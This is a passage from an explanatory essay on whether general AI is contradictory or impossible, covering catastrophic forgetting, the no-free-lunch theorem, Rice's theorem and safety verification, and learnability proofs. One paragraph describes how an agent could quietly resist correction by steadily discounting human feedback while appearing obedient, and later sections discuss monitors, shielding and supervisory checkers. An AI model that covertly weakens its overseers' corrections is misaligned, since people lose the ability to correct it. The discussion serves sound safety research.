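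### Learning new things without losing old ones

An agent that keeps learning can also lose what it has learned. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add 1 to other numbers, and then to add 2. It quickly lost the first skill while learning the second. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network uses the same parameters for many tasks, and training on a new task can move them away from the values that worked for an old one.

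Suppose a network has a single parameter, w, and its error is w² on the old task and (1 − w)² on the new one. No value of w gives zero error on both, because the old task requires w = 0 and the new one requires w = 1. A compromise of 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 on each. This is a trade-off between stability (keeping old skills) and plasticity (being able to gain new ones). A second parameter, used only for the new task, would remove the conflict, but adding parameters usually raises capacity, which increases the amount of data needed for a worst-case guarantee.

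How much a model forgets when it learns something new depends on the training method. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89% when they updated all the parameters, and by 71% when they used a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. It fell by only 11% when they updated just the memory entries most relevant to the new facts, and the model learned those facts equally well.

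Stability can also interfere with learning. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), trained networks on a long series of image tasks. Accuracy on new tasks fell from as high as 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task. The networks kept learning much better when the researchers regularly reset a small share of the networks' least useful units.

None of this makes stability and plasticity contradictory. People forget things and find some skills harder to learn with age, yet they have enough of both to count as generally intelligent. Developers can also avoid forgetting by freezing a language model's weights and keeping new information in notes outside it. The DGM did something similar by leaving its language model fixed and storing improvements as code. Such arrangements may not match the way people learn over years, but that would be a limit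 of present methods rather than a logical contradiction.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, connect the loss of plasticity with the protection of goals. An agent can obstruct its own correction without openly refusing anything. It could keep learning from its results at work while giving less and less weight to feedback from people. If each edit cut that weight by a fifth, about 11% would remain after ten edits, though the agent might seem as competent and obedient as before. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest reserving some of the agent's capacity for learning from future corrections. This works only if the agent can't use that capacity for anything else, so its designers would have to prevent it from modifying at least one part of itself.

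## Does generality contradict finite resources or guaranteed safety?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin showed that an agent can lose its worst-case guarantee if it can reach too many rules. An older result, David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996), seems to threaten generality more directly. It implies that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A critic can fit this into the schema by arguing that an AGI has to learn well in general and also has to be a finite system with its own particular way of learning, and that the theorem seems to rule out any system that meets both requirements.

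### No free lunch

Suppose someone finds three kinds of mushroom, each either edible or poisonous. She learns the truth about two of them and has to guess the third. There are eight ways to label three mushrooms. If the first two are edible, two labellings remain, one in which the third is edible and one in which it's poisonous. The same is true for any other pair of labels. So if all eight labellings are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time, including tossing a coin.

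Wolpert's theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Every learner has the same expected error on the inputs it hasn't seen, averaged over all labellings with equal weight. This depends on the equal weights, which make the labels a learner has seen useless for predicting the others.

Now suppose that simple labellings are more likely. Let "all edible" and "all poisonous" each have a probability of 1/4, and let the other six labellings each have a probability of 1/12. After two edible mushrooms, the probability that the third is edible is 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), which is 3/4. The table compares three guessers, all of whom toss a coin if the first two mushrooms differ.

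| If the first two mushrooms match, the guesser | Score with equal weights | Score when simple labellings are more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the third to match them | 50% | 67% |
| Expects the third to differ | 50% | 33% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

A different set of weights would put the second guesser ahead, so a learner does well only if its expectations suit the world it's in.

Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence breaks the tie in the same way. It gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, so an agent that expects simple patterns gets a better score. But simplicity depends on the language of the descriptions. The labelling "edible, edible, poisonous" would be simple in a language that had a single word for it. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that any computable agent can come close to the top score if the language is contrived enough.

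Whether expecting simplicity helps a learner therefore depends on what the actual world is like. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2024), Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that real data are nothing like a typical labelling. Of all the ways to label 100 mushrooms, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than a plain list of the labels. Real datasets often have descriptions that are shorter by much more than ten bits. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could also compress data from unrelated fields, and that language models favoured simple sequences even before training.

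The theorem still holds, but this means that its average is mostly over problems nobody will ever meet. One learner could also plausibly serve many fields, because they share a kind of simplicity. This doesn't show that the inductive biases of today's networks are good enough for everything people do.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (quoted in The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*). He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans.

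Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, every finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he called brains "extremely general" and argued that such a system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

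LeCun answered that they were mostly disagreeing about vocabulary, and that what a brain can do efficiently matters more than what it could do with unlimited time. He also argued that brains can implement only a vanishingly small share of the possible functions that answer yes or no to each signal from the optic nerve. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible signals, a number with 301,030 digits, and so $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ such functions. LeCun estimated that 3.2 quadrillion bits would be enough to describe all the connections in a brain, so brains can implement at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ of them.

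LeCun's arithmetic is right, but a similar limit applies to any machine of practical size, and nearly all of the missing functions are patternless tables that nobody would use. His count is a good argument that nothing is universal, which Hassabis had already conceded. It doesn't settle whether people can fairly be called "general". The word is useful for describing a general hospital, even though the hospital can't cure every disease.

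In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called "AGI" a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized". A year later, he told a summit in India that "we don't have general intelligence at all", according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. In the same talk he called large language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, which is a claim about present methods, and presented his new company's plan to get there by another route. A comment in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* points out that he expects machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which most definitions would count as AGI.

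In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) propose a different goal: a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that they can do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* summarises their objection to AGI as a dilemma: definitions that demand true generality conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, while definitions based on human abilities aren't general. The first point is a sound objection to anyone who wants a machine that is best at everything, but the second is only about the name. Their proposed goal is also harder to reach than AGI under most of the six definitions.

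### General at which tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI*, by Angshul Majumdar, builds this dependence on the world into a definition of AGI. Under this definition, anyone who calls a system an AGI has to specify a task distribution, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory, data and other resources. The system then has to meet nine conditions, which include doing well on most of the tasks, learning new ones within a limit, benefiting from earlier practice, and judging accurately how likely it is to succeed.

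One of the paper's four main results is that the same system can qualify as general for one mix of tasks but not for another. The proof is about as simple as this example. A system that writes good letters but can't fix a tap is general if it only has to write letters, but not if it only has to fix taps.

Another result is about fragility. Suppose a system can fail on up to 5% of its tasks and still count as general, and it currently meets none that it can't do. It stops counting as general if tasks it can't do come to make up more than 5% of the total. Majumdar describes this as sensitivity to "arbitrarily small" changes, but the theorem requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. A smaller change is enough only if the system was already close to its limit.

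A further result concerns how well practice on some tasks predicts performance on new ones. If a system practises on n tasks, the average gap between its practice score and its true score satisfies:

$$\text{average gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

I measures how much information the finished system retains about the tasks it practised on. With 10,000 tasks and an I of 50, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Majumdar concludes that if I is small, practice scores can't be reliable evidence of broad ability. But the formula implies the opposite, because a small I makes the gap small. The formula limits how misleading practice scores can be on average, but it doesn't limit what a system can learn.

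The fourth result, that no program can certify AGI correctly in every case, relies on Rice's theorem, which also underlies the arguments about safety.

None of this makes AGI contradictory. *The Relativity of AGI* calls it a "category error" to predict when AGI will arrive without naming the tasks, but a forecaster can name them. Most of the six definitions already specify tasks roughly, though people who chose different tasks might disagree about whether a system qualified as AGI.

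### Is human-level intelligence like the set of all sets?

Some critics go further than calling the term incomplete and compare "human-level intelligence" to the set of all sets, which standard mathematics rules out. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Mathematicians avoided the paradox by letting a description pick out members only from a set that already exists. This also rules out a set of all sets, because applying Russell's description to it would bring the paradox back.

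People can think about how they think, learn how to learn, and then reflect on that too, so any list of human abilities will leave something out. Critics infer that "everything people can do" has no coherent meaning, and therefore that nobody can build a machine to match it.

But something can be open-ended without being contradictory. Any finite list of English sentences also leaves some out, because you can always make a new one by putting "She said that" in front of the longest. English is still a coherent language, and children learn it with finite brains. Russell's set is contradictory because its definition implies that it both is and is not a member of itself, whereas the description of human abilities doesn't imply that any ability is both on the list and off it.

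The mathematicians' remedy also works here. One can start with an existing collection of tasks, such as every job advertised in Lisbon last year, and pick out those that a typical adult could learn to do. The resulting target is definite except for the vagueness of "typical". If the comparison did show that human-level intelligence is impossible, it would also show that people don't have it.

### Rice's theorem

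The argument from safety is usually that a machine can't be both general and provably safe. None of the six definitions of AGI requires proof of safety, so even if this argument is sound, it doesn't show that AGI is impossible. It would still matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to build only machines proved safe.

Henry Gordon Rice published the basic theorem in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a user's files, rather than properties of its text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

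The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose that someone had a perfect checker for file deletion, and wanted to know whether a program P ever stops on a given input:

1. Write a new program that runs P on that input inside a sealed simulation, where P can't touch any real files.
2. If P stops, the new program deletes the user's files. It does nothing else.
3. The new program deletes files if and only if P stops.
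4. So the checker's verdict on the new program would settle whether P stops.

A perfect checker would work for every program and every input, but it can't exist because Turing proved that no algorithm can settle all of these cases.

For the same reason, *The Relativity of AGI* concludes that no program can correctly sort every system into AGIs and non-AGIs, and that any plan for self-improvement that needs such a program is "ill-posed". Even if that's right, a system could be an AGI without anyone having a perfect test for it. The definition also includes a budget, which weakens the argument. If each task has a time limit, an examiner can run the system on every task in a finite list, or on a sample from an infinite one, and count its successes. With 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the specified mix, she can be 95% confident that the measured success rate is within about 4.3 percentage points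 of the true one. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its agents through broadly similar tests, without certifying anything.

### The verification trilemma

A checker that can't be perfect can still be useful. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita argues that no checker for highly expressive systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound checker never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one has a running time that doesn't grow too fast as the systems get bigger.

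| What the checker gives up | An example | What that costs |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | It approves everything | It approves dangerous systems |
| Completeness | It approves only what it can quickly prove safe | It rejects some safe systems |
| Tractability | It examines every state a finite system could reach | It may take far too long |

The last row shows why finite hardware doesn't remove the difficulty. A controller with 20 bits of memory has about a million states, which a computer checking a billion states a second could get through in about a millisecond. With 100 bits, the same computer would need about 40 trillion years. There are often shortcuts, because many states behave alike. By 1990, engineers had methods that could check some systems with more than $10^{20}$ states by handling large groups of them together. But Gumbau Mezquita argues that no shortcut works quickly in every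 case, assuming that some problems that need only a modest amount of memory can't be solved in a modest amount of time. Researchers believe this assumption but haven't proved it.

Gabriel Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that engineers could avoid undecidability by building only finite machines that are guaranteed to stop. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this lets engineers check any one fixed machine, but doesn't provide an algorithm for establishing the safety of every possible finite configuration. That is correct, but engineers who have built one machine only need to check that machine.

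Engineers can also design a system so that it's easy to check. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires. The proof assumed that the hardware and certain other components worked correctly. Rice's theorem allows such proofs about particular programs and rules out only a method that works for all programs. Proving a large language model safe would be much harder, partly because nobody knows how to specify exactly what makes a conversation safe.

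### Does safety survive self-modification?

The second half of Gumbau Mezquita's argument concerns systems that modify themselves. If a rule for self-modification can turn some safe programs into unsafe ones, then under certain conditions no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next change will affect its safety. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe (or staying unsafe) after a change. This problem differs from the Löbian obstacle, which limits what an agent can prove about successors that reason as it does.

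The paper also claims that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and which is therefore no longer general. This doesn't follow. A program that controls a greenhouse heater could rewrite its forecasting method every night, while every version passes its chosen temperature through the same small filter, which replaces anything above 30 degrees with 30. If no rewrite can alter the filter, the program may behave differently every day for years but will never set the heater above 30 degrees, and a short proof of this covers every future version. The paper allows something similar when it discusses "shielding", in which an external monitor restricts what the agent can do. It rightly says that this sacrifices some self-improvement, but none of the six definitions requires unrestricted self-improvement.

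Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AGI supervising the first would miss some failures if it were weaker, and would need its own supervisor if it were strong enough, and so on without end. But a weak checker can sometimes be enough, because it's often easier to check an answer than to find one. Someone who can't solve a difficult sudoku can still check a completed grid. In proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof that it is safe, and a simple checker verifies the steps. The checker rejects safe programs whose proofs are missing or too long, so it gives up completeness and keeps the other two.

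### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, come closer to the schema, because they prove that three properties can't all occur in one system. An earlier version of their paper used "safe" in place of "accurate" and "artificial general intelligence" in place of "human-level reasoning". Their definitions are strict:

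- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may say "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it's accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof is easiest to follow for a system, A, that checks whether programs stop, always finishes, and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that uses A to check whether G itself stops. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

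1. If A says that G stops, then G runs forever and A is wrong.
2. A is accurate, so it doesn't say that G stops.
3. Therefore G stops.

Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and prove that G stops. A can't give that answer without making it false. So people can solve a problem that A can't, which means A doesn't reason at human level in the required sense. Training a new version of A to handle G doesn't help, because the new version will fail in the same way on another program.

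This incompatibility is genuine, and it extends beyond programs that stop. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, for finding routes through a network, and for detecting whether a program enters a harmful state. They also note that a system could fail on these cases and still solve "a vast number" of others.

However, an accurate and trusted person would also fail the definition of human-level reasoning. Suppose Anna never asserts anything false, and everyone knows it. Consider the sentence "Anna will never assert this sentence." If she asserted it, it would be false, so she never does, which makes it true. Everyone except Anna can say that it's true. This doesn't make her less intelligent than other people, who would have the same problem with sentences about themselves if they were equally reliable. Real people avoid the problem by making mistakes, and an AGI could do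 the same.

### How much error is acceptable?

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that state probabilities and may be off by as much as 0.25. A system that always finishes and stays within that margin on every program must answer "don't know" for some program that stops with a probability of at least 0.99. So a looser margin isn't enough if it has to hold in every case. Their theorems do leave room for a system that is occasionally wrong by any amount, as long as it's right often enough across the tasks it meets.

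Gumbau Mezquita also objects to relying on tests. If a checker approves any system that behaves well on a finite set of inputs, someone can build a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. But the builder has to know the inputs in advance. If the examiner chooses them at random after the system is finished, the tests will probably catch a system that fails often. Passing 3,000 such tests without a failure gives about 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 0.1%.

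That figure holds only if the tests resemble the situations the system will face and the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. It also provides little assurance against rare disasters. A failure rate of 0.1% might be fine for a system that recommends films, but over a million decisions about dam gates it would allow up to about a thousand failures.

For such work, engineers can limit what the system can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as three properties that designers can restrict separately where safety is critical. A robotic lawn mower has a lot of autonomy but little generality or intelligence. A future self-driving car might drive better than any person and still pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it could do little except drive. Restricting generality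 this way gives up some of what makes a system an AGI, but only for the part of the job that needs the guarantee. A general system could plan a dam's maintenance, forecast the rainfall and suggest when to open the gates, while a small controller that engineers have proved correct blocks any command that would flood the valley.

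## Has anyone proved that machine learning cannot reach human-level intelligence?

The theorems about checking programs leave open whether anyone could create a general system by training it on data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that nobody could do so in a realistic amount of time. They call creating systems with human-level cognition "intrinsically computationally intractable".

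This claim is weaker than the claim that AGI is a contradiction in terms. The group accepts, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human-level intelligence could exist, but they deny that machine learning could find it. In their view, anything companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may impress people but won't behave much like a human mind.

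### Dr Ingenia's problem

The paper imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like system from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Her conditions are ideal because the data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and at least one program that would do the job is sure to exist.

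Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia gets examples from a distribution D and has to find a program A, no longer than a limit K, for which:

$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

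The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation from D. The fraction on the right is the score for choosing behaviours at random, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some power of n, such as 1/n². With that margin, 100-bit situations and yes-or-no behaviours, the program would only need to be right 50.01% of the time. Her method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

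Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They deliberately made its requirements lenient, reasoning that if even this problem is intractable, building a convincing human-like system from messy real data must be harder still.

### The Ingenia theorem

The proof relies on a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each consisting of a string of n bits and a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true:

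1. An efficient program of length k or less predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of that length predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss.

The task is to say which case holds. This can be hard even though the two cases are very different. Suppose an encryption program produced the labels using a secret key. A short program containing the key could predict every label, yet the labels might look random to anyone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable in general, given assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

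Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on any case of Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. She treats the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and sets K equal to k.
2. She runs her method on the examples, which gives her a program.
3. She tries the program on fresh examples and counts its correct answers.
4. She repeats this many times and keeps the best program.
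5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, she answers "perfect". If not, she answers "chance".

When a perfect program exists, her method has a reasonable chance of finding one that beats a coin toss. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts give her a better than 99% chance of at least one success. When no program beats a coin toss, nothing she finds will pass the test. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So she has no fast method for AI-by-Learning, which is the Ingenia theorem.

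Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this result that scaling up to situations of real-world complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data, and that existing systems must be wrong in "exponentially many situations". They also apply the result to single abilities such as language and reasoning, and argue that nobody could build a mind piece by piece, because fitting the pieces together would then have to be intractable.

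### Human data and arbitrary data

D is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr Ingenia, but in the proof it is whatever the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, which might be the output of an encryption program. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this switch as the central flaw. A method that learns well from human behaviour may be useless on encrypted labels, so Dr Ingenia can't assume it will work at step 2.

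The original paper's appendix closes this gap by requiring her method to learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof then works, but it's about a method that can learn from any data that an efficient program could generate. As Guerzhoy points out, computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions can't be learned efficiently from examples. The difference between what the theorem shows and what the headline claim needs is clear in symbols, where M is any fast learning method:

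$$\text{Shown: } \forall M\;\exists D \;\; M \text{ fails on } D \qquad\qquad \text{Needed: } \forall M \;\; M \text{ fails on } D_{\text{human}}$$

No key opens every lock, but that doesn't show that no key opens your front door.

Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" and get an equally good proof that no machine can learn to label the photographs. But Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network to do this well in 2012. The same substitution would also give a proof that no machine can learn to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey, which takes only some addition and a comparison.

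It also undermines the claim that the real problem must be harder than Dr Ingenia's. Van Rooij and colleagues made her problem easier in some ways, for instance by giving her perfect data, but harder in another, by requiring a method that works on all data. They didn't show that her problem is easier overall.

The bar is so low that one can also check the claim directly against human behaviour. Suppose each behaviour is a typed reply of up to 20 characters. A random string is almost never something a person would say, but a program that answers every message with "I don't know" will sometimes give a reply that a person might give, say once in every 50 messages. If that share does not fall as messages get longer, the program beats random choice by about two percentage points and solves AI-by-Learning for this data. So van Rooij and colleagues are wrong to say that existing systems necessarily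 fall short of the standard in their theorem. They could exclude this program by raising the bar, but the proof would still be about arbitrary data.

A program can also be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be reliable. There are about 10³⁰ situations that can be described in 100 bits. A program that failed in one in a million of them would fail in about 10²⁴ situations, but its users would hardly ever notice.

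### Could the proof be repaired?

A repaired proof would have to show that human behaviour itself is hard to learn. That would first require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. What is known suggests it's far from arbitrary. Someone playing chess makes legal moves, for example, and photographs of natural scenes share a great deal of structure.

One possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out complicated algorithms, including encryption, with pen and paper. If someone encrypts messages with a secret key, no learner can predict the results from the messages alone. Guerzhoy accepts this but says the failure isn't interesting, because the person's next-door neighbour couldn't predict the results either, and nobody would doubt the neighbour's intelligence for that. The problem might also become much easier if the data included the key or the intermediate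 steps. To repair the proof, someone would therefore have to find a part of human behaviour that machines can't learn and that matters for general intelligence.

A proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, which suit a learner to some kinds of data. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was designed to look for the same small patterns all over a picture, which suits photographs. Children show that there are also biases that suit human behaviour in general. A child in Seoul becomes fluent in Korean within a few years, even though she would be no better than anyone else at predicting encrypted labels. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that engineers will find these biases.

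*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists this reply, originally a preprint, as a 2026 article in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original proof. The newer paper adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. If no physical process could do this in a reasonable time, then either something astronomically unlikely happened here or a standard assumption of complexity theory is false. This is a good reason to doubt that every way of creating minds is intractable. But evolution had billions of years and didn't learn from samples of human conversation, so it doesn't show that machine learning will succeed.

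The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the broader objection that complexity theory "does not say anything practical" about the limits of AI. It describes the theory's results as mainly about fully general, deterministic solutions as problems grow. The point about determinism doesn't apply here, because the Ingenia theorem also covers methods that use randomness and succeed only occasionally, but the point about generality does. For example, finding the shortest round trip through any set of cities is intractable, yet researchers have found provably shortest routes for particular problems with tens of thousands of stops.

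Van Rooij and Guest have not always worded the claim the same way. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, reported a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That wording is more careful than the paper's abstract, but the missing assumptions concern the data as much as the models. In a table of mistakes for researchers to avoid, van Rooij and Guest repeat the stronger message that AI systems are decoys and "cannot scale".

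They also object to treating AI models as theories of the mind, and this objection doesn't depend on the theorem. An article from Radboud University explains it with tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. In the same way, a system that predicted human behaviour might not explain it. This is a good warning to psychologists, but a machine could be generally intelligent without helping anyone understand how people think.

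### The infinite choice barrier

Max Schlereth's "infinite choice barrier" (2025) uses an undecidability theorem to reach a stronger conclusion. He defines AGI as an algorithm that performs every cognitive task at human level or better, and considers an infinite range of problems. He argues that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether a program stays within a given distance of the best answer on all of them. He infers that no program does so. But Rice's theorem rules out only an algorithm that sorts every program correctly, and many programs may still have the property. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it always prints 0, yet a program whose only instruction is "print 0" does. The argument also requires near-perfect answers to every problem, which people don't give either.

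### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments by whether their conclusion is that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what the models can represent, or not a computation at all. Surprisingly many of these arguments are about learning. So is the argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, although Landgrebe and Smith present it as a claim of mathematical impossibility. They restate it and answer some objections in their essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

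Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they don't attribute intelligence to anything beyond the physical world. They accept that a computer could run a model of a complex system if someone had the right equations and starting conditions. They also accept that neural networks are flexible enough. By the universal approximation theorems, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as you like. But these theorems don't guarantee that training will find the right network, or that there is a fixed function to find.

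They argue that nobody can ever obtain the right model. In their sense of the term, a complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. They count every organism, including humans, as such a system. Science can model these systems only partly and for limited purposes, and they think intelligence depends on the whole system working together. As evidence, they point out that alcohol or psychiatric illness can disturb a person's thinking by affecting only part of the brain.

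But this shows only that a brain works badly when something interferes with its parts. A different design might not need those parts.

### A gamble that shrinks most people's money

The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Rolling one die 6,000 times gives an average of about 3.5, for example, and so does rolling 6,000 dice once. For a quantity X that changes over time, the condition is:

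$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

The left side is the long-run average for a single case, and the right side is the average over all possible cases. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages differ or the long-run average doesn't exist.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss decides whether your wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of these is 1.05, so the expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But one win and one loss together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, which is 0.9. That is a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% per round. For someone who starts with £100:

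| Rounds played | Average wealth | Typical (median) wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90.00 |
| 10 | £162.89 | £59.05 |
| 100 | about £13,150 | £0.52 |

A few very lucky players pull up the average. After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players have more money than they started with.

Wealth in this gamble is non-ergodic, but every figure in the table comes from a simple and exact mathematical model. The multipliers themselves are ergodic, since one player's long record will contain about as many 1.5s as 0.6s. A program could therefore learn the model by watching a few thousand rounds, estimating the odds and working out the rest. So a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model and learn.

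Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply and say that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", because those lack recurrent patterns. They may be right that most complex systems are much less regular than a coin toss. But their argument then depends on this lack of patterns, which doesn't follow from the definition of ergodicity. Human behaviour has many patterns. People stop at red lights, greet their colleagues and put their verbs in predictable places. The essay itself describes language models as computable partial models that mostly get syntax right. To prove impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that what such models leave out is both too irregular to learn and necessary for general intelligence.

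### When the future differs from the training data

The essay connects ergodicity to machine learning through the standard assumption that training examples and later cases come from the same distribution. If they do, a learner's error on the training examples is a good guide to its later error. Landgrebe and Smith argue that non-ergodic processes break this assumption because they keep producing situations unlike those in the training data.

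Non-ergodicity and a changing distribution are separate properties, though. The gamble is non-ergodic even though its odds never change. The distribution can also change while the process stays ergodic. If engineers train a heating controller on January's weather and switch it on in July, it will encounter temperatures that were not in its training data, even if the seasons repeat perfectly forever.

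A change in the distribution does remove the usual guarantee, and that is a serious practical problem for machine learning. But a learner can do well without a guarantee if it has picked up a rule that still applies. A child who learns to carry digits by adding two-digit numbers, rather than just memorising the answers, can use the same method on ten-digit numbers. Researchers have to test a particular network to find out whether it has learned such a rule or only memorised answers.

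Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they say people have this ability. On their own view, then, a purely physical system can have it. One reply to them goes further, citing a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain. These are fair objections to using the principle to show that AGI is feasible.

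Their third answer is weaker. They say even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process, and wouldn't predict an open environment. But a person's life is also one such path, and a person can't predict an open environment either. A simulated brain that did as well as a person would be generally intelligent.

### Rapaport on practical limits

Rapaport, replying to the book's first edition, argued that it shows at most a practical limit of current mathematics. The new essay doesn't resolve this objection. It calls its conclusion "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but its main premise is still that the necessary models are unobtainable. A proof would have to establish that the human mind cannot create the mathematics required, and near the end the essay states this only as an opinion, using the words "do not think".

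In the book, they supported this opinion by citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who had ruled out such a revolution in mathematics. Rapaport objects that this is an appeal to authority, and that early hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus although their descendants invented it. He also quotes a textbook on complex systems, cited in the book, that describes such systems as "algorithmic".

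Rapaport also objects that people get by without predicting complex systems accurately, which Landgrebe and Smith think an AGI would need to do. This objection would hold even if perfect models were impossible. He notes that their examples of complex systems include steam engines, which engineers built without being able to analyse them exactly. He also thinks an AGI need not copy a brain. People differ widely in intelligence, so a machine would only have to reach the human range, by whatever method worked.

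The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition Rapaport quotes with approval. On this view, incomplete models are a normal condition of intelligence. In a busy emergency department, for example, a good doctor has to treat a patient before she knows everything that's wrong with him.

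Landgrebe and Smith could still be right that the partial models machines can learn will always lack something essential. But whether a partial model is good enough depends on what the system has to do and how well it does it, and no theorem about perfect prediction can settle that.

### The evidence from coding tests

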